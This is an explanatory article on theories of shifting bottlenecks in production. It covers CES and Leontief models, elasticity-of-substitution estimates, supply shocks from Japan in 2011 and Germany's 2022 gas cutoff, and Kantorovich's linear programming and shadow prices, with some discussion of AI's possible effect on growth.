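# Theories of shifting bottlenecks: why relieving one constraint on growth exposes the next

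## What makes an input a bottleneck, and why the bottleneck moves

A bottleneck is the input, process or task whose capacity currently limits the output of a whole system. Bottlenecks arise wherever production needs several things at once. For example, a field needs both water and nitrogen, and a laboratory needs both instruments and scientists. In the first half of the nineteenth century, the agricultural chemist Carl Sprengel, and after him Justus von Liebig, taught that a crop grows when given more of its scarcest nutrient but not when given more of a plentiful one. Economists, factory managers, historians of technology and computer engineers later developed their own versions of this idea, and some economists now use them to study how far AI could speed up growth.

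Most of these theories describe how, once there is enough of the scarcest input, a different input becomes the scarcest, and adding more of the first then contributes little or nothing to growth.

### Three inputs in fixed proportions

Take a workshop that makes tables. Every table needs one hour of a carpenter's labour, one hour of machine time and one board of timber, and none of these can stand in for another. Each week the workshop has 100 hours of labour, 120 hours of machine time and 150 boards. Its output is the smallest of these quantities:

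Y = min(100, 120, 150) = 100 tables

Labour is the bottleneck. The limit on labour is a binding constraint, meaning that the workshop reaches it exactly and would produce more if it were loosened slightly. Machine time and timber have slack, because labour runs out while 20 machine hours and 50 boards are still unused.

Now the owner doubles the labour to 200 hours. Output rises only to 120, because at that point the machines are fully busy. The first 20 extra hours produce the whole gain and the other 80 are idle. If the owner then raises machine time from 120 hours to 200, output climbs to 150, where the timber runs out. The carpenters are as skilled as ever, yet the value of one more hour of their work has gone from one table to zero. (Economists call that value the shadow price of labour.)

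The gain from relieving a bottleneck therefore depends on how much output can rise before another input limits it. An owner who knew only that labour was short could not have said whether doubling it would add 20 tables or 100. If the workshop has exactly 120 hours of labour and 120 of machine time, both are bottlenecks, and an extra hour of only one adds no output.

A min function can also handle inputs needed in other proportions. If each table took two boards, the owner would divide the number of boards by two before comparing it with the other inputs. Wassily Leontief's input-output tables describe whole economies with fixed coefficients of this kind.

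### Inputs that partly replace one another

Few real workshops are so rigid, since a careful carpenter wastes less timber and a better machine saves handwork. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which John Hicks introduced in 1932. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that producers use when the inputs' relative price changes by one per cent. Suppose σ is 0.5 and wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines. Firms then use about 5% more machine time per hour of labour. Because this shift is smaller than the rise in relative wages, labour takes a larger share of their spending.

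Inputs are complements, needed together, when σ is below 1, and substitutes when it is above 1. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) calls these "gross complements" and "gross substitutes", and classes labour and capital today as complements, or at most on the border between the two.

The usual way to put σ into a formula is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow brought it into economics in 1961, as Biddle (2020) recounts in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*. For three inputs it reads:

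Y = (a₁X₁^ρ + a₂X₂^ρ + a₃X₃^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The X's are quantities of the inputs, and the a's are weights that add up to one. The expression is an average, and σ determines which kind. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, notes that ρ = 1 (σ = ∞) gives the ordinary arithmetic mean, ρ = 0 (σ = 1) the geometric mean, ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5) the harmonic mean, and ρ = −∞ (σ = 0) the minimum. As σ falls, the smallest quantities weigh more heavily in the average, until at zero only the smallest counts.

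The geometric case, σ = 1, is called Cobb-Douglas, and *May's Instability in Large Economies* (2019) describes the CES function as a bridge between it and Leontief's fixed proportions. If two inputs have equal weights and equal quantities and one is halved, doubling the other restores output in full under Cobb-Douglas. At σ = 0.5, no finite quantity of the other input is enough to restore output, and at σ = 0, adding more of it has no effect.

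Suppose that in the workshop σ is 0.5 and the three weights are equal. Output is then the harmonic mean of the three quantities. The table compares this output with that of the rigid case as the owner makes the same two purchases.

| Labour, machine time, timber | Output, fixed proportions | Output, σ = 0.5 | Cost shares at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 120, 150 | 100 | 120 | 40%, 33%, 27% |
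| 200, 120, 150 | 120 | 150 | 25%, 42%, 33% |
| 200, 200, 150 | 150 | 180 | 30%, 30%, 40% |

An input's cost share is the fraction of total spending that goes to it. If each input is paid what its last unit adds to output, this share also measures how tightly the input binds. For example, if labour has a 40% share, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.4%. In the rigid workshop, the share is 1 for the bottleneck and 0 for every other input, so it jumps when the bottleneck changes. In the flexible workshop, every input limits output to some degree, and the largest share passes gradually from labour to machine time to timber, in the same order as before. So when σ is above zero, "the bottleneck" is shorthand for the input that currently binds most tightly.

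### The gain from one unlimited input

When inputs are complements, an economy gains only a finite amount if one input becomes unlimited while the others stay fixed, and that amount can be calculated in a few steps.

The bracket in the CES formula is a sum with one term for each input. An input's cost share, s, equals its term's fraction of that sum; Jones and Tonetti (2026) use this relation in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* to read productivity off data on incomes. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so as the quantity of the input grows without limit its term shrinks to zero. What remains of the bracket is the fraction 1 − s. Output is the bracket raised to the power 1/ρ, which is the same as −σ/(1 − σ). Output therefore rises by the factor

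(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

In its original state, the flexible workshop has s = 0.4 for labour and σ = 0.5, so the factor is 1/0.6, or 1.67. Even unlimited labour would raise output only from 120 tables to 200.

The next table applies the formula to an input that initially accounts for half of total cost. It also shows the gains from doubling the input and from multiplying it by ten.

| σ | Input doubled | Input × 10 | Input unlimited |
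|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.17 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 1.37 | 2.31 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.77 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 1.41 | 2.96 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | no ceiling |

The last column is extremely sensitive to σ near 1, while the column for doubling hardly changes. Someone who watched an input double could not easily tell σ = 0.83 from σ = 1, although the first implies a ceiling of 32 and the second implies none. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which computes several of the same ceilings, notes that estimates of σ often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. It calls extrapolating from there across several orders of magnitude "truly heroic", and adds that economists favour the CES form more for its convenience than for evidence that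 it holds over such a wide range. Extrapolation is less of a problem at low values of σ, because a tenfold increase in the input already brings output close to its ceiling.

Most published estimates of the elasticity of substitution, σ, are low. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis that estimates σ for capital and labour at 0.3, and two recent papers with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They regard these figures as upper bounds on σ between individual tasks, because firms can also respond to price changes by shifting whole tasks from workers to machines, which makes capital and labour look more substitutable than the tasks are. They use 0.3 as their baseline.

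Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for small inputs: an infinite amount of some task raises GDP by that task's share of GDP. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so infinite software would raise it by about 2%. The formula gives 2% at σ = 0.5 and slightly under 1% at σ = 0.3. The rule breaks down for large shares, where the result depends mainly on σ. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports another of Jones's examples, in which half of all inputs are taken over by AI and GDP rises by 19%. The formula gives that number at σ = 0.2, but at σ = 0.5 the same change would double GDP.

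All this holds the other inputs fixed, which makes sense for a whole economy that cannot quickly get more workers or land. A single firm or laboratory can take the money it used to spend on the input that is now free and buy more of the others. Benjamin Jones calculates the effect for a research budget. When an input with a share s of spending becomes unlimited, the budget for everything else grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s), which multiplies output by (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ)) in total. With s at one third and σ at 0.5, output rises 2.25-fold, compared with 1.5-fold when the other inputs stay fixed. Even if inputs must be used in fixed proportions, the laboratory gains something, because it can buy more of every input that still costs money. The calculation assumes that the laboratory is too small to push up the prices of what it buys.

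### Where the limit lies, what moves it, and how long relief takes

Theories of bottlenecks answer different questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

The direct way to find the current bottleneck is to add a little of one input and see whether output rises. Where markets work well, an input's share of costs also indicates how much it limits output. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, and Trammell and Korinek report that this share is not appreciably rising, which is part of their case that a hard resource limit is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future. But cost shares are a guide only to small changes. If every input except resources became unlimited, the formula with s = 0.95 would cap output at 20 times its present level for σ = 0.5, and at less than four times for σ = 0.3. An input that is a minor expense today can therefore become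 the limit once other inputs have grown enough. Where prices do not reflect scarcity, as in a planned economy or on a factory floor, people have to look for queues and idle machines instead.

Other theories explain why the bottleneck moves. The workshop owner moved it by relieving it, but growth can also move it without anyone intending it. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines multiply while some complementary input stays in fixed supply, and the fixed input's share of income rises towards 100%. Several older theories focus on how people react. Managers who fear a shortage hoard materials and make it worse, investors build plants to supply an industry that has outgrown its suppliers, and inventors work on whichever part of a machine lags behind the rest.

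Neither the min function nor the CES function includes time, so neither shows how long it takes to relieve a bottleneck. Carpenters can work overtime this week, but a new machine may take months to arrive, and timber takes decades to grow. People can also redesign production so that it needs less of whatever is scarce, which amounts to raising σ. Forethought reports that estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods, and that Cobb-Douglas, with σ = 1, describes long-run growth well. Its explanation, which Charles Jones proposed in 2003, is that a sudden influx of labour is at first limited by the available capital, but over the years firms invent methods that suit the new mix of labour and capital.

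The history of computing suggests that such adjustment has limits. Jones and Tonetti note that a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. If σ is below 1, an input's share should fall as it becomes more plentiful, and this one fell even though firms had a quarter of a century to reorganise. The earlier rise is harder to explain if computers had a fixed set of uses. Most likely, businesses were then moving new tasks onto computers fast enough to outweigh the fall in price.

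The main theories give different answers partly because their authors had different systems in view:

- 1936: Wassily Leontief's input-output analysis, for a national economy whose industries buy from one another.
- 1939: Leonid Kantorovich's linear programming, for factories in the Soviet planned economy.
- 1958: Albert Hirschman's unbalanced growth, for poor countries trying to industrialise.
- 1967: Gene Amdahl's law, for computers that divide a job among many processors.
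- 1967: William Baumol's cost disease, for economies where some services gain little in productivity.
- 1969 and 1983: Nathan Rosenberg's technical imbalances, for industrial machinery, and Thomas Hughes's reverse salients, for electric power systems.
- 1980: János Kornai's shortage economy, for the socialist planned economies of Eastern Europe.
- 1984: Eliyahu Goldratt's theory of constraints, for the factory floor.
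- 1993: Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, for products that one badly done task can ruin, and for the income gap between rich and poor countries.

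## Fixed input proportions and Leontief's input-output analysis

The owner of the table workshop took the supply of timber and machines as given. In a whole economy, other industries make these things and need inputs of their own. A sawmill needs machines, a machine builder needs steel, and a steel mill needs machines. Making more tables therefore uses up capacity in industries that sell nothing to table makers. Wassily Leontief, a Russian-American economist at Harvard, found a way to add up all these indirect needs. He published his first results, for the American economy, in 1936.

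### From a table of sales to a list of required outputs

An input-output table has a row and a column for each industry. The row shows where the industry's product goes, and the column shows what the industry buys. Here is a table for an economy that makes only steel and machines, with each good measured in units that cost one dollar in the year the table covers.

| Product | Used by steel mills | Used by machine builders | Final demand | Gross output |
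|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 24 | 36 | 60 | 120 |
| Machines | 48 | 12 | 60 | 120 |
| Labour and other primary inputs | 48 | 72 | | |

Final demand consists of sales to households, government, foreign buyers and firms that invest. Gross output also includes what the industries use up in production.

A technical coefficient is the amount of one good that an industry uses per unit of its own output. Steel mills use 48 units of machines to make 120 units of steel, so that coefficient is 48/120, or 0.4. The four coefficients form a matrix A with the rows (0.2, 0.3) for steel and (0.4, 0.1) for machines. Leontief assumed that these numbers stay the same when output changes. If x₁ and x₂ are the gross outputs of steel and machines, and d₁ and d₂ the final demands, then

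x₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + d₁

x₂ = 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + d₂

In matrix form this is x = Ax + d. Moving Ax to the left gives (I − A)x = d, where I is the identity matrix, and solving for x gives

x = (I − A)⁻¹d

The matrix (I − A)⁻¹ is the Leontief inverse, and here its rows are (1.5, 0.5) and (0.67, 1.33). Its first column shows that delivering one more unit of steel to final users requires 1.5 units of steel output and 0.67 units of machine output. The extra half unit of steel goes into making steel and the machines the mills use. With final demand of (60, 60), the formula gives the gross outputs in the table, (120, 120).

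Following the orders round by round gives the same answer. Final users want 60 units of each good. Making those takes another 30 of each, making the 30 takes another 15, and so on, so the total approaches 120 of each.

The rounds shrink only if the industries produce more than they consume. In 1949, David Hawkins and Herbert Simon stated the exact condition, which for two industries is that 1 − a₁₁ and (1 − a₁₁)(1 − a₂₂) − a₁₂a₂₁ must both be positive. In other words, making a unit of steel must use up less than one unit of steel, counting the steel needed to make the machines it uses. Here the two values are 0.8 and 0.6. If each unit of machines took 1.8 units of steel instead of 0.3, the second value would be zero and the economy could not deliver anything to final users, however large its factories.

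### Finding the next bottleneck in advance

The Hawkins-Simon condition covers technology but not capacity. Suppose the mills can make at most 130 units of steel and the machine builders 150 units of machines, and final demand for both goods grows by the same percentage. Gross outputs then grow by that percentage too. Steel output can rise only from 120 to 130 units, so expansion stops at 8.3%, with capacity for another 20 machines still idle.

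If the country enlarges its steel capacity to 180, the economy could grow 50% before running short of steel. But the machine builders reach their capacity of 150 at 25% growth, so the economy stops growing there and uses only 20 of the 50 new units of steel capacity. A planner with the table could have foreseen this before building the mills. The basic model leaves out construction time, though, and counts the steel and machines needed to build a mill as part of final demand.

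American officials used the method for this kind of question. During the Second World War the Bureau of Labor Statistics worked with Leontief on a table for 1939, to estimate how demobilisation would affect each industry. In 1947 three of its economists, Jerome Cornfield, Duane Evans and Marvin Hoffenberg, calculated what full employment in 1950 would require. Houses, cars and machinery need a lot of steel indirectly, so the calculation suggested that the steel industry would not have the spare capacity many people expected once military orders ended. In 1950 American mills made about 97 million short tons, close to their full capacity. This was a success for the method, but one forecast is weak evidence, and the Korean War, which began that June, added to demand. The Air Force later paid for a much more detailed table, for 1947, to check whether its mobilisation plans would run into shortages.

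Soviet planners faced the same problem and tried to solve it by hand. For each major product, officials at Gosplan, the state planning agency, drew up a material balance, with production, imports and stocks on one side and all planned uses on the other. When uses exceeded supply, they could raise the production target, but that increased the need for other products and upset other balances. Correcting all the balances repeatedly would have led to Leontief's solution, but with hundreds of products and little time, planners made few rounds. Instead, they often cut deliveries to low-priority users or assumed that factories would manage with less material.

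The two-industry economy shows what stopping early costs. Suppose the government wants 10 more units of steel for final use. The planners add the 2 units of steel and 4 units of machines needed to make it, and stop. They have then planned for 12 more units of steel and 4 of machines, when the plan really needs 15 and 6.7. Somewhere in the economy, factories will run short. (Kornai's explanation of why shortage became chronic under planning goes well beyond such errors of arithmetic.)

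### How fixed are the coefficients?

The accuracy of these calculations depends on the assumption of fixed coefficients, which price changes offer a way to check. When an input's relative price changes, its share of spending changes by about 1 − σ times as much in percentage terms. If a furniture maker needs a set amount of lumber per chair (σ = 0), a 10% rise in lumber's price raises its share by about 10%, while at σ = 1 the share stays the same.

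Atalay's *How Important Are Sectoral Shocks?* (2017) applied this test to American input-output tables for 1997 to 2013, with 30 industries and the ten largest suppliers of each. Comparing prices and spending directly can mislead, because a change in productivity may affect both. Atalay therefore also made estimates using only the price movements that changes in military spending could explain. A military build-up raises demand for ships and aircraft, and so for the metals and instruments used to make them, regardless of productivity changes in other industries that buy the same metals.

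Atalay's estimates of σ between intermediate inputs were around −0.1, with a standard error of about 0.2. A negative value makes no economic sense here, so Atalay treated σ as close to zero and used 0.1 in later calculations. In those calculations, shocks to particular industries account for 83% of the variation in aggregate output growth, compared with 21% when all the elasticities are set to 1. If inputs are this hard to replace, much of what looks like a general slump or boom may start in a few industries.

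A newer estimate, from Gosselin (2026), *Sector-Specific Substitution and the Effect of Sectoral Shocks*, is somewhat higher. The paper uses tables for 66 American industries up to 2024 and compares different inputs of the same industry in the same year, which removes the effect of anything that affects the whole industry. It also separates switching between inputs from switching to imported versions of the same input. With one σ for all industries, the estimate is 0.29. With a separate σ for each, 62 of the 66 estimates are below 1 and the median is about 0.42. The estimate is zero for eight industries, including oil refining, paper and rail transport, 0.53 for motor vehicles, and 0.85 for computer systems design.

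The figures for single industries deserve less trust than the general pattern. Gosselin reports that Poirier and Vermandel (2025) also found a low common value, 0.22, using a different method and 32 broader industries. But they put oil refining at 1.08, the highest of their industries.

### Factories cut off from Japan

Yearly data on whole industries can hide what happens inside a firm when a part fails to arrive. The earthquake and tsunami that struck Japan on 11 March 2011 let economists study this. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015), in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, studied American subsidiaries of Japanese companies, for which Japanese inputs made up about 22% of costs, against 1% for other firms. They compared these subsidiaries' monthly imports and output with those of other multinationals of similar size in similar industries. Monthly output figures did not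 exist for most firms, so they used exports to Canada and Mexico instead.

Output fell immediately, and roughly one for one with imported inputs. In May, its low point, it was about half its normal level. Direct production figures for Japanese carmakers' North American plants show a similar drop of almost 60%, which suggests that the stand-in for output was a good measure. If σ had been 1, halving an input with a 22% cost share would have cut output by only about 14%.

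A one-for-one fall does not by itself prove fixed proportions, because a firm that could shed workers and machines might shrink whatever its σ. But these firms kept most of their workforce and still could not use the spare labour to make up for the missing parts. When Boehm and colleagues estimated the production function directly, they found a σ of 0.2 between Japanese and other materials, and 0.03 between materials as a whole and the firm's own labour and capital. Other American firms that used Japanese inputs had a σ between materials of 0.42 to 0.62. The subsidiaries bought mostly from their own parent groups, probably specialised parts that no one else made, so their rigidity may be an extreme case.

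The subsidiaries also imported fewer parts from countries the earthquake had not hit, since those parts were of little use without the Japanese ones. A bottleneck therefore hurts other suppliers as well as customers. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues found in *Supply Chain Disruptions* that the disruption spread upstream and downstream through supply chains.

### Germany without Russian gas

This evidence gave reason to expect severe economic damage when Germany faced the loss of Russian gas in 2022. Russia had supplied about 55% of Germany's gas. The head of the chemical company BASF warned that a cutoff could destroy the economy, and many people feared that a gas shortage would reduce the supply of glass, then of bottles, and then of medicine.

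In March 2022 a group of economists predicted that a complete stop to Russian gas deliveries would cost Germany 1 to 3% of output in the first year. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations put the loss at 6 to 12%. Russia began to cut deliveries in June and halted flows through its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) report in *The Power of Substitution* that German GDP grew by almost 2% in 2022 as a whole, fell by 0.4% in the last quarter, and then stagnated for three quarters.

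Moll and Schularick were among the March forecasters, so they were judging their own prediction. They acknowledge that actual growth cannot be compared directly with a forecast of the loss relative to an economy that keeps its gas. Still, a 12% loss would mean that Germany would otherwise have grown by about 12%, which is absurd.

Industry used 26% less gas than in earlier years. If proportions had been fixed all along the supply chain, industrial production should have fallen by about as much. Output fell by nearly 20% in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass, but only slightly in the rest of industry. Customers of the chemical plants could import ammonia instead of buying it from a German factory that needed gas to make it. σ can be near zero in a single plant but higher in the whole economy because buyers can switch from plants that need a scarce input to plants that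 do not. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that firms that each have fixed proportions can add up to an economy with a σ of 1.

Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, added that the forecast assumed the government would leave price signals and incentives in place, and that there are many examples of governments doing the opposite.

### Why large shortages cost more than small ones

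With fixed proportions, a 20% shortage of any essential input cuts output by 20%, even if the input is gas, which accounted for only about 1% of German spending. Moll and colleagues calculate that raising σ from zero to 0.05 reduces the loss to 2.7%. Their formula is the CES function with gas as one input and everything else as the other. Applying it to shortages of different sizes gives the following losses of output.

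| Cut in gas supply | σ = 0 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 30% | 11% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| 41% | 41% | 25% | 8% | 0.5% |

A little substitution protects well against a moderate shortage but much less against a severe one. Germans used about 20% less gas between July 2022 and March 2023 than in the same months of earlier years. But the lost Russian supply equaled 41% of normal use, and extra imports from Norway, the United States and elsewhere filled much of the gap. Without those imports, the optimistic forecast might have been badly wrong. Germany's experience is therefore evidence for the value of alternative suppliers at least as much as for the value of flexible production.

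David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi worked out the general version of this result for economies with many industries. An older theorem, by Charles Hulten, gives the effect of a small shock as the size of the shock times the affected industry's sales relative to GDP. Baqaee and Farhi added a second term for the way that share changes. As Moll and colleagues apply it to gas imports, the formula is

change in log spending ≈ s × Δlog m + ½ × Δs × Δlog m

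where m is the quantity of gas imported and s is its share of national spending. When inputs are complements, a shortage drives the price up by more than the quantity falls, so s rises and the second term adds to the loss. For a 30% cut, with the share rising from 1.2% to 4.8%, the two terms come to about −0.4% and −0.6%, for a total loss of about 1%. The share did in fact roughly quadruple, from about 1% to about 4%.

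The second term also makes the effects of good and bad shocks unequal. If an input becomes more plentiful, its share falls, and the gain is smaller than Hulten's theorem implies. Baqaee and Farhi estimated in 2019 that such effects almost tripled the impact of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. But the formula is an approximation, and it works poorly when the share changes very sharply, as it does when a shortage is severe and σ is very low.

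### From weeks to years

Like σ between capital and labour, σ between materials tends to rise with time. Economists call this the Le Chatelier principle, after a rule in chemistry that Paul Samuelson brought into economics in 1947. In the first weeks of a shortage, a firm can use only the equipment, contracts and designs it already has, but over years it can replace machines, test new suppliers and redesign the product. One German firm, for example, was able to convert a glass furnace from gas to oil once it had some months to do so. Whether a firm makes such changes depends on how long it expects the shortage to last, because few firms will rebuild a factory for a short disruption.

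India's tariff cuts of the early 1990s were permanent, which gave firms good reason to adapt. Peter and Ruane (2026), in *Intermediate Input Substitutability*, used the resulting price changes to estimate how readily Indian factories switched between eight broad categories of materials. They found a long-run elasticity of substitution (σ) well above 1, and much lower values over shorter periods or after temporary price changes.

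Trade between countries also adjusts slowly. Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar (2023), in *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities*, found that a 1% rise in tariffs reduces imports by about 0.76% at first and about 2% in the long run, and that the full response takes seven to ten years. These estimates measure how readily buyers change the country they buy from, which is easier than doing without the product.

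A planner can therefore use Leontief's coefficients with some confidence to find next year's bottleneck, but should not expect them to hold in ten years. Some inputs remain hard to replace even over longer periods. In the same Indian factories where one material could readily replace another, Peter and Ruane (2022), in *The Aggregate Importance of Intermediate Input Substitutability*, found that σ was below 1 between energy, materials and services as broad groups, and between purchased inputs and the factory's own labour and capital.

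## Linear programming and the value of relieving a constraint

Leontief's method allows only one way to make each good, so a planner who knows what final users want has nothing left to choose. Most factories can make the same thing in several ways, for example on an old machine or a new one. Linear programming finds the best mix of these methods when resources are scarce. It also gives a shadow price for each resource, equal to the gain from having slightly more of it.

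### The plywood problem

In 1938, engineers from the Soviet Plywood Trust brought a problem to Leonid Kantorovich, a 26-year-old mathematics professor in Leningrad. The trust had eight machines for peeling veneer and five kinds of material. Some machines were relatively better at one material than another, and the trust wanted the largest possible output with the materials in set proportions. The best plan can always be found among a finite number of extreme plans, which leave most of the 40 machine-material pairings unused. But Kantorovich estimated that comparing them all would mean solving about a billion systems of equations.

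He found a much shorter way, which he published in 1939 as *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (English translation 1960). Its simplest example is a metal shop whose product has two parts. The table gives the shop's daily output if each group of machines makes only one of the two parts.

| Machines | First part | Second part | Second parts given up per first part |
|---|---|---|---|
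| Three milling machines | 30 | 60 | 2 |
| Three turret lathes | 60 | 90 | 1.5 |
| One automatic lathe | 30 | 80 | 2.67 |

If every machine makes equal numbers of both parts, the shop completes 77 sets a day. Kantorovich instead gave each part a value, which he called a resolving multiplier, and had each machine make the part that gave its output the higher value. If the first part counts as 2 and the second as 1, the turret lathes' daily output is worth 120 when they make first parts and 90 when they make second parts, so they make first parts. The automatic lathe's output is worth 60 with first parts and 80 with second parts, so it makes second parts. The milling machines' output is worth 60 either way, so they can even out the totals by making 26 first parts and 6 second parts. The shop now completes 86 sets a day, 11% more, with the same machines.

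To find the multipliers, Kantorovich started with a guess and checked which part ran short. He then raised that part's multiplier until some machine did equally well by switching to it, and repeated these steps until the totals could match. For the plywood machines, he had to find only five multipliers. The resulting plan produced 4.8% more than one in which every machine processed all five materials in the required proportions. The gain was small because the machines had similar relative strengths.

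The multipliers depend on which machines the shop has. At the values above, the automatic lathe accounts for 26.7 sets a day, but another would add only about 22, because it would make second parts plentiful and raise the value of a first part from 2 second parts to 2.67.

The booklet had a print run of 1,000, according to *In the service of plenty*, a history of Kantorovich's career, and Western researchers did not learn of it until the late 1950s. By then they had developed the same ideas independently. Tjalling Koopmans, a Dutch-American economist, worked on routes for merchant ships during the Second World War, and George Dantzig studied scheduling problems for the US Air Force. In 1947 Dantzig devised the simplex method, which starts from one extreme plan and moves to a better neighbouring one until no neighbour is better. Van de Panne and Rahnama later showed in *The First Algorithm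 for Linear Programming* that Kantorovich's procedure is equivalent to the simplex method with a special rule for choosing the next step.

### The primal and the dual

Suppose a workshop makes x batches of tables and y batches of chairs a week. A batch of tables earns a profit of 3 (in hundreds of dollars) and a batch of chairs earns 5. Tables need one hour per batch on a planer, and chairs need two hours on a lathe. In the finishing room, a batch of tables takes three hours and a batch of chairs takes two. Each week the workshop has 4 planer hours, 12 lathe hours and 18 finishing hours. The owner's problem, called the primal, is to

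maximise 3x + 5y

subject to x ≤ 4, 2y ≤ 12, 3x + 2y ≤ 18, and x, y ≥ 0

The best plan is x = 2 and y = 6, which earns 36. The lathe and the finishing room are then fully busy, while the planer is idle half the time.

One way to find the shadow prices is to add an hour of one resource and solve the problem again. With 13 lathe hours, the workshop makes 6.5 batches of chairs. The extra chairs use up finishing time, so it makes only 1.67 batches of tables. Profit rises from 36 to 37.5, so the extra lathe hour is worth 1.5. An extra finishing hour is worth 1, and an extra planer hour is worth nothing.

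The dual problem gives all three prices at once. Imagine a firm that wants to rent the workshop's entire capacity, at hourly prices a for the planer, b for the lathe and c for the finishing room. The owner will agree only if the hours needed for each batch bring in at least as much rent as the batch would earn. The firm wants to pay as little as possible, so its problem is to

minimise 4a + 12b + 18c

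subject to a + 3c ≥ 3, 2b + 2c ≥ 5, and a, b, c ≥ 0

The solution is a = 0, b = 1.5 and c = 1. The total rent is 36, the same as the owner's profit. A chain of inequalities shows why the rent can never be less:

3x + 5y ≤ (a + 3c)x + (2b + 2c)y = ax + b(2y) + c(3x + 2y) ≤ 4a + 12b + 18c

The first step uses the owner's conditions on rent, and the last uses the limits on capacity. Any prices the owner would accept therefore put a ceiling on the profit from any possible plan. If a plan and a set of prices both come to 36, neither can be improved.

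The two ends of the chain can be equal only if both inequalities hold as equalities. A resource with hours left over must therefore have a price of zero, a rule known as complementary slackness. Every product the workshop makes must also earn exactly the rent on the hours it uses. Koopmans (1975), in *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, listed these among the basic relationships between production and prices in any linear model.

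This workshop has two bottlenecks because it makes two products. In general, apart from ties, the best plan has as many binding constraints as it has products. (Followers of Goldratt, whose method looks for a single constraint, later argued with users of linear programming over how to choose a product mix.)

### Shadow prices hold only over a range

Now suppose that the owner changes only the number of finishing hours.

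| Finishing hours | Tables, chairs (batches) | Profit | Planer price | Lathe price | Finishing price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0, 5 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 18 | 2, 6 | 36 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 30 | 4, 6 | 42 | 3 | 2.5 | 0 |

Each additional finishing hour is worth 2.5 up to a total of 12 hours, 1 from there to 24 hours, and nothing after that. At 24 hours profit reaches 42, and the planer and lathe stop it from rising further. Lacaze (1978), in *Two Linear Decentralized Procedures*, began from the general property that the best attainable value is a piecewise linear function of the limits, and each set of prices is valid only on its own piece.

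An owner who increased finishing time from 18 hours to 30 because each extra hour was worth 1 would expect to gain 12 but would gain only 6. The purchase would also raise the shadow price of planer time from zero to 3 per hour, so the machine that had stood half idle would become the most valuable per hour. If the owner had also bought two more planer hours, profit would have risen to 48. That second purchase would have looked worthless at the original shadow prices, because extra planer time added nothing until there was more finishing time. Shadow prices can therefore identify the best small step, but to plan a large expansion the owner has to solve the problem again with the new capacities.

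### Why planners could not run an economy this way

Kantorovich hoped that the same calculation could guide the whole Soviet economy. *In the service of plenty* describes how he wrote a longer and less mathematical account of it in 1942, which his friend, the mathematician Sergei Sobolev, sent to Gosplan. In 1954 the vice rector of his university wrote to the Soviet premier that the method would raise GDP by 50 to 70%. Gosplan's economists rejected it both times. They objected that prices for machines and land contradicted Marx's theory that labour alone creates value, and that the method needed too much information and computing power. They accepted it only for local tasks such as planning transport and cutting materials.

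Kantorovich had answered some criticisms about data in 1939, arguing that any plan needs figures on machine speeds and material use, and that errors in them would tend to average out. Someone who picks the larger of two eggs may get a rotten one, but someone who picks the 500 largest of 1,000 will almost certainly do well. This is a good argument about random errors, but it fails when the people who supply the figures benefit from slanting them, as Soviet managers did. A manager who understated a factory's capacity could expect an easier target.

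Non-linearity was another obstacle. A linear model assumes that running a process at half its scale takes half the inputs and yields half the output. But in many industries, large plants are much more productive than small ones, and Koopmans called such increasing returns the most conspicuous limitation of these models. Accounting for increasing returns requires different and much heavier calculations, and planners can no longer reliably find the best plan by using prices that measure the value of one more unit.

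Ideology was probably a smaller obstacle in the long run than incentives were. By 1965 Kantorovich had won the Lenin Prize, and the Academy of Sciences had an institute for mathematical economics. Yet Katsenelinboigen (1986), who had worked in the field for fifteen years, concluded in *Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union* that it had no significant effect on the country's economic development. He thought political leaders liked mathematical methods because they promised efficiency without any loss of power. But the methods gave people no personal interest in producing more efficiently, beyond meeting the plan.

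### Kornai and Lipták's two-level planning

In Hungary, the economist János Kornai and the mathematician Tamás Lipták looked for a way to make the national problem smaller. Kornai and Liptak (1965), in *Two-Level Planning*, divided it into a separate linear programme for each sector, with a central office sharing out resources. The procedure works in rounds:

1. The centre gives each sector output targets and a quota of every scarce resource.
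2. Each sector solves its own programme and reports its shadow prices.
3. The centre moves resources to the sectors where they have the highest shadow prices, and the next round begins.

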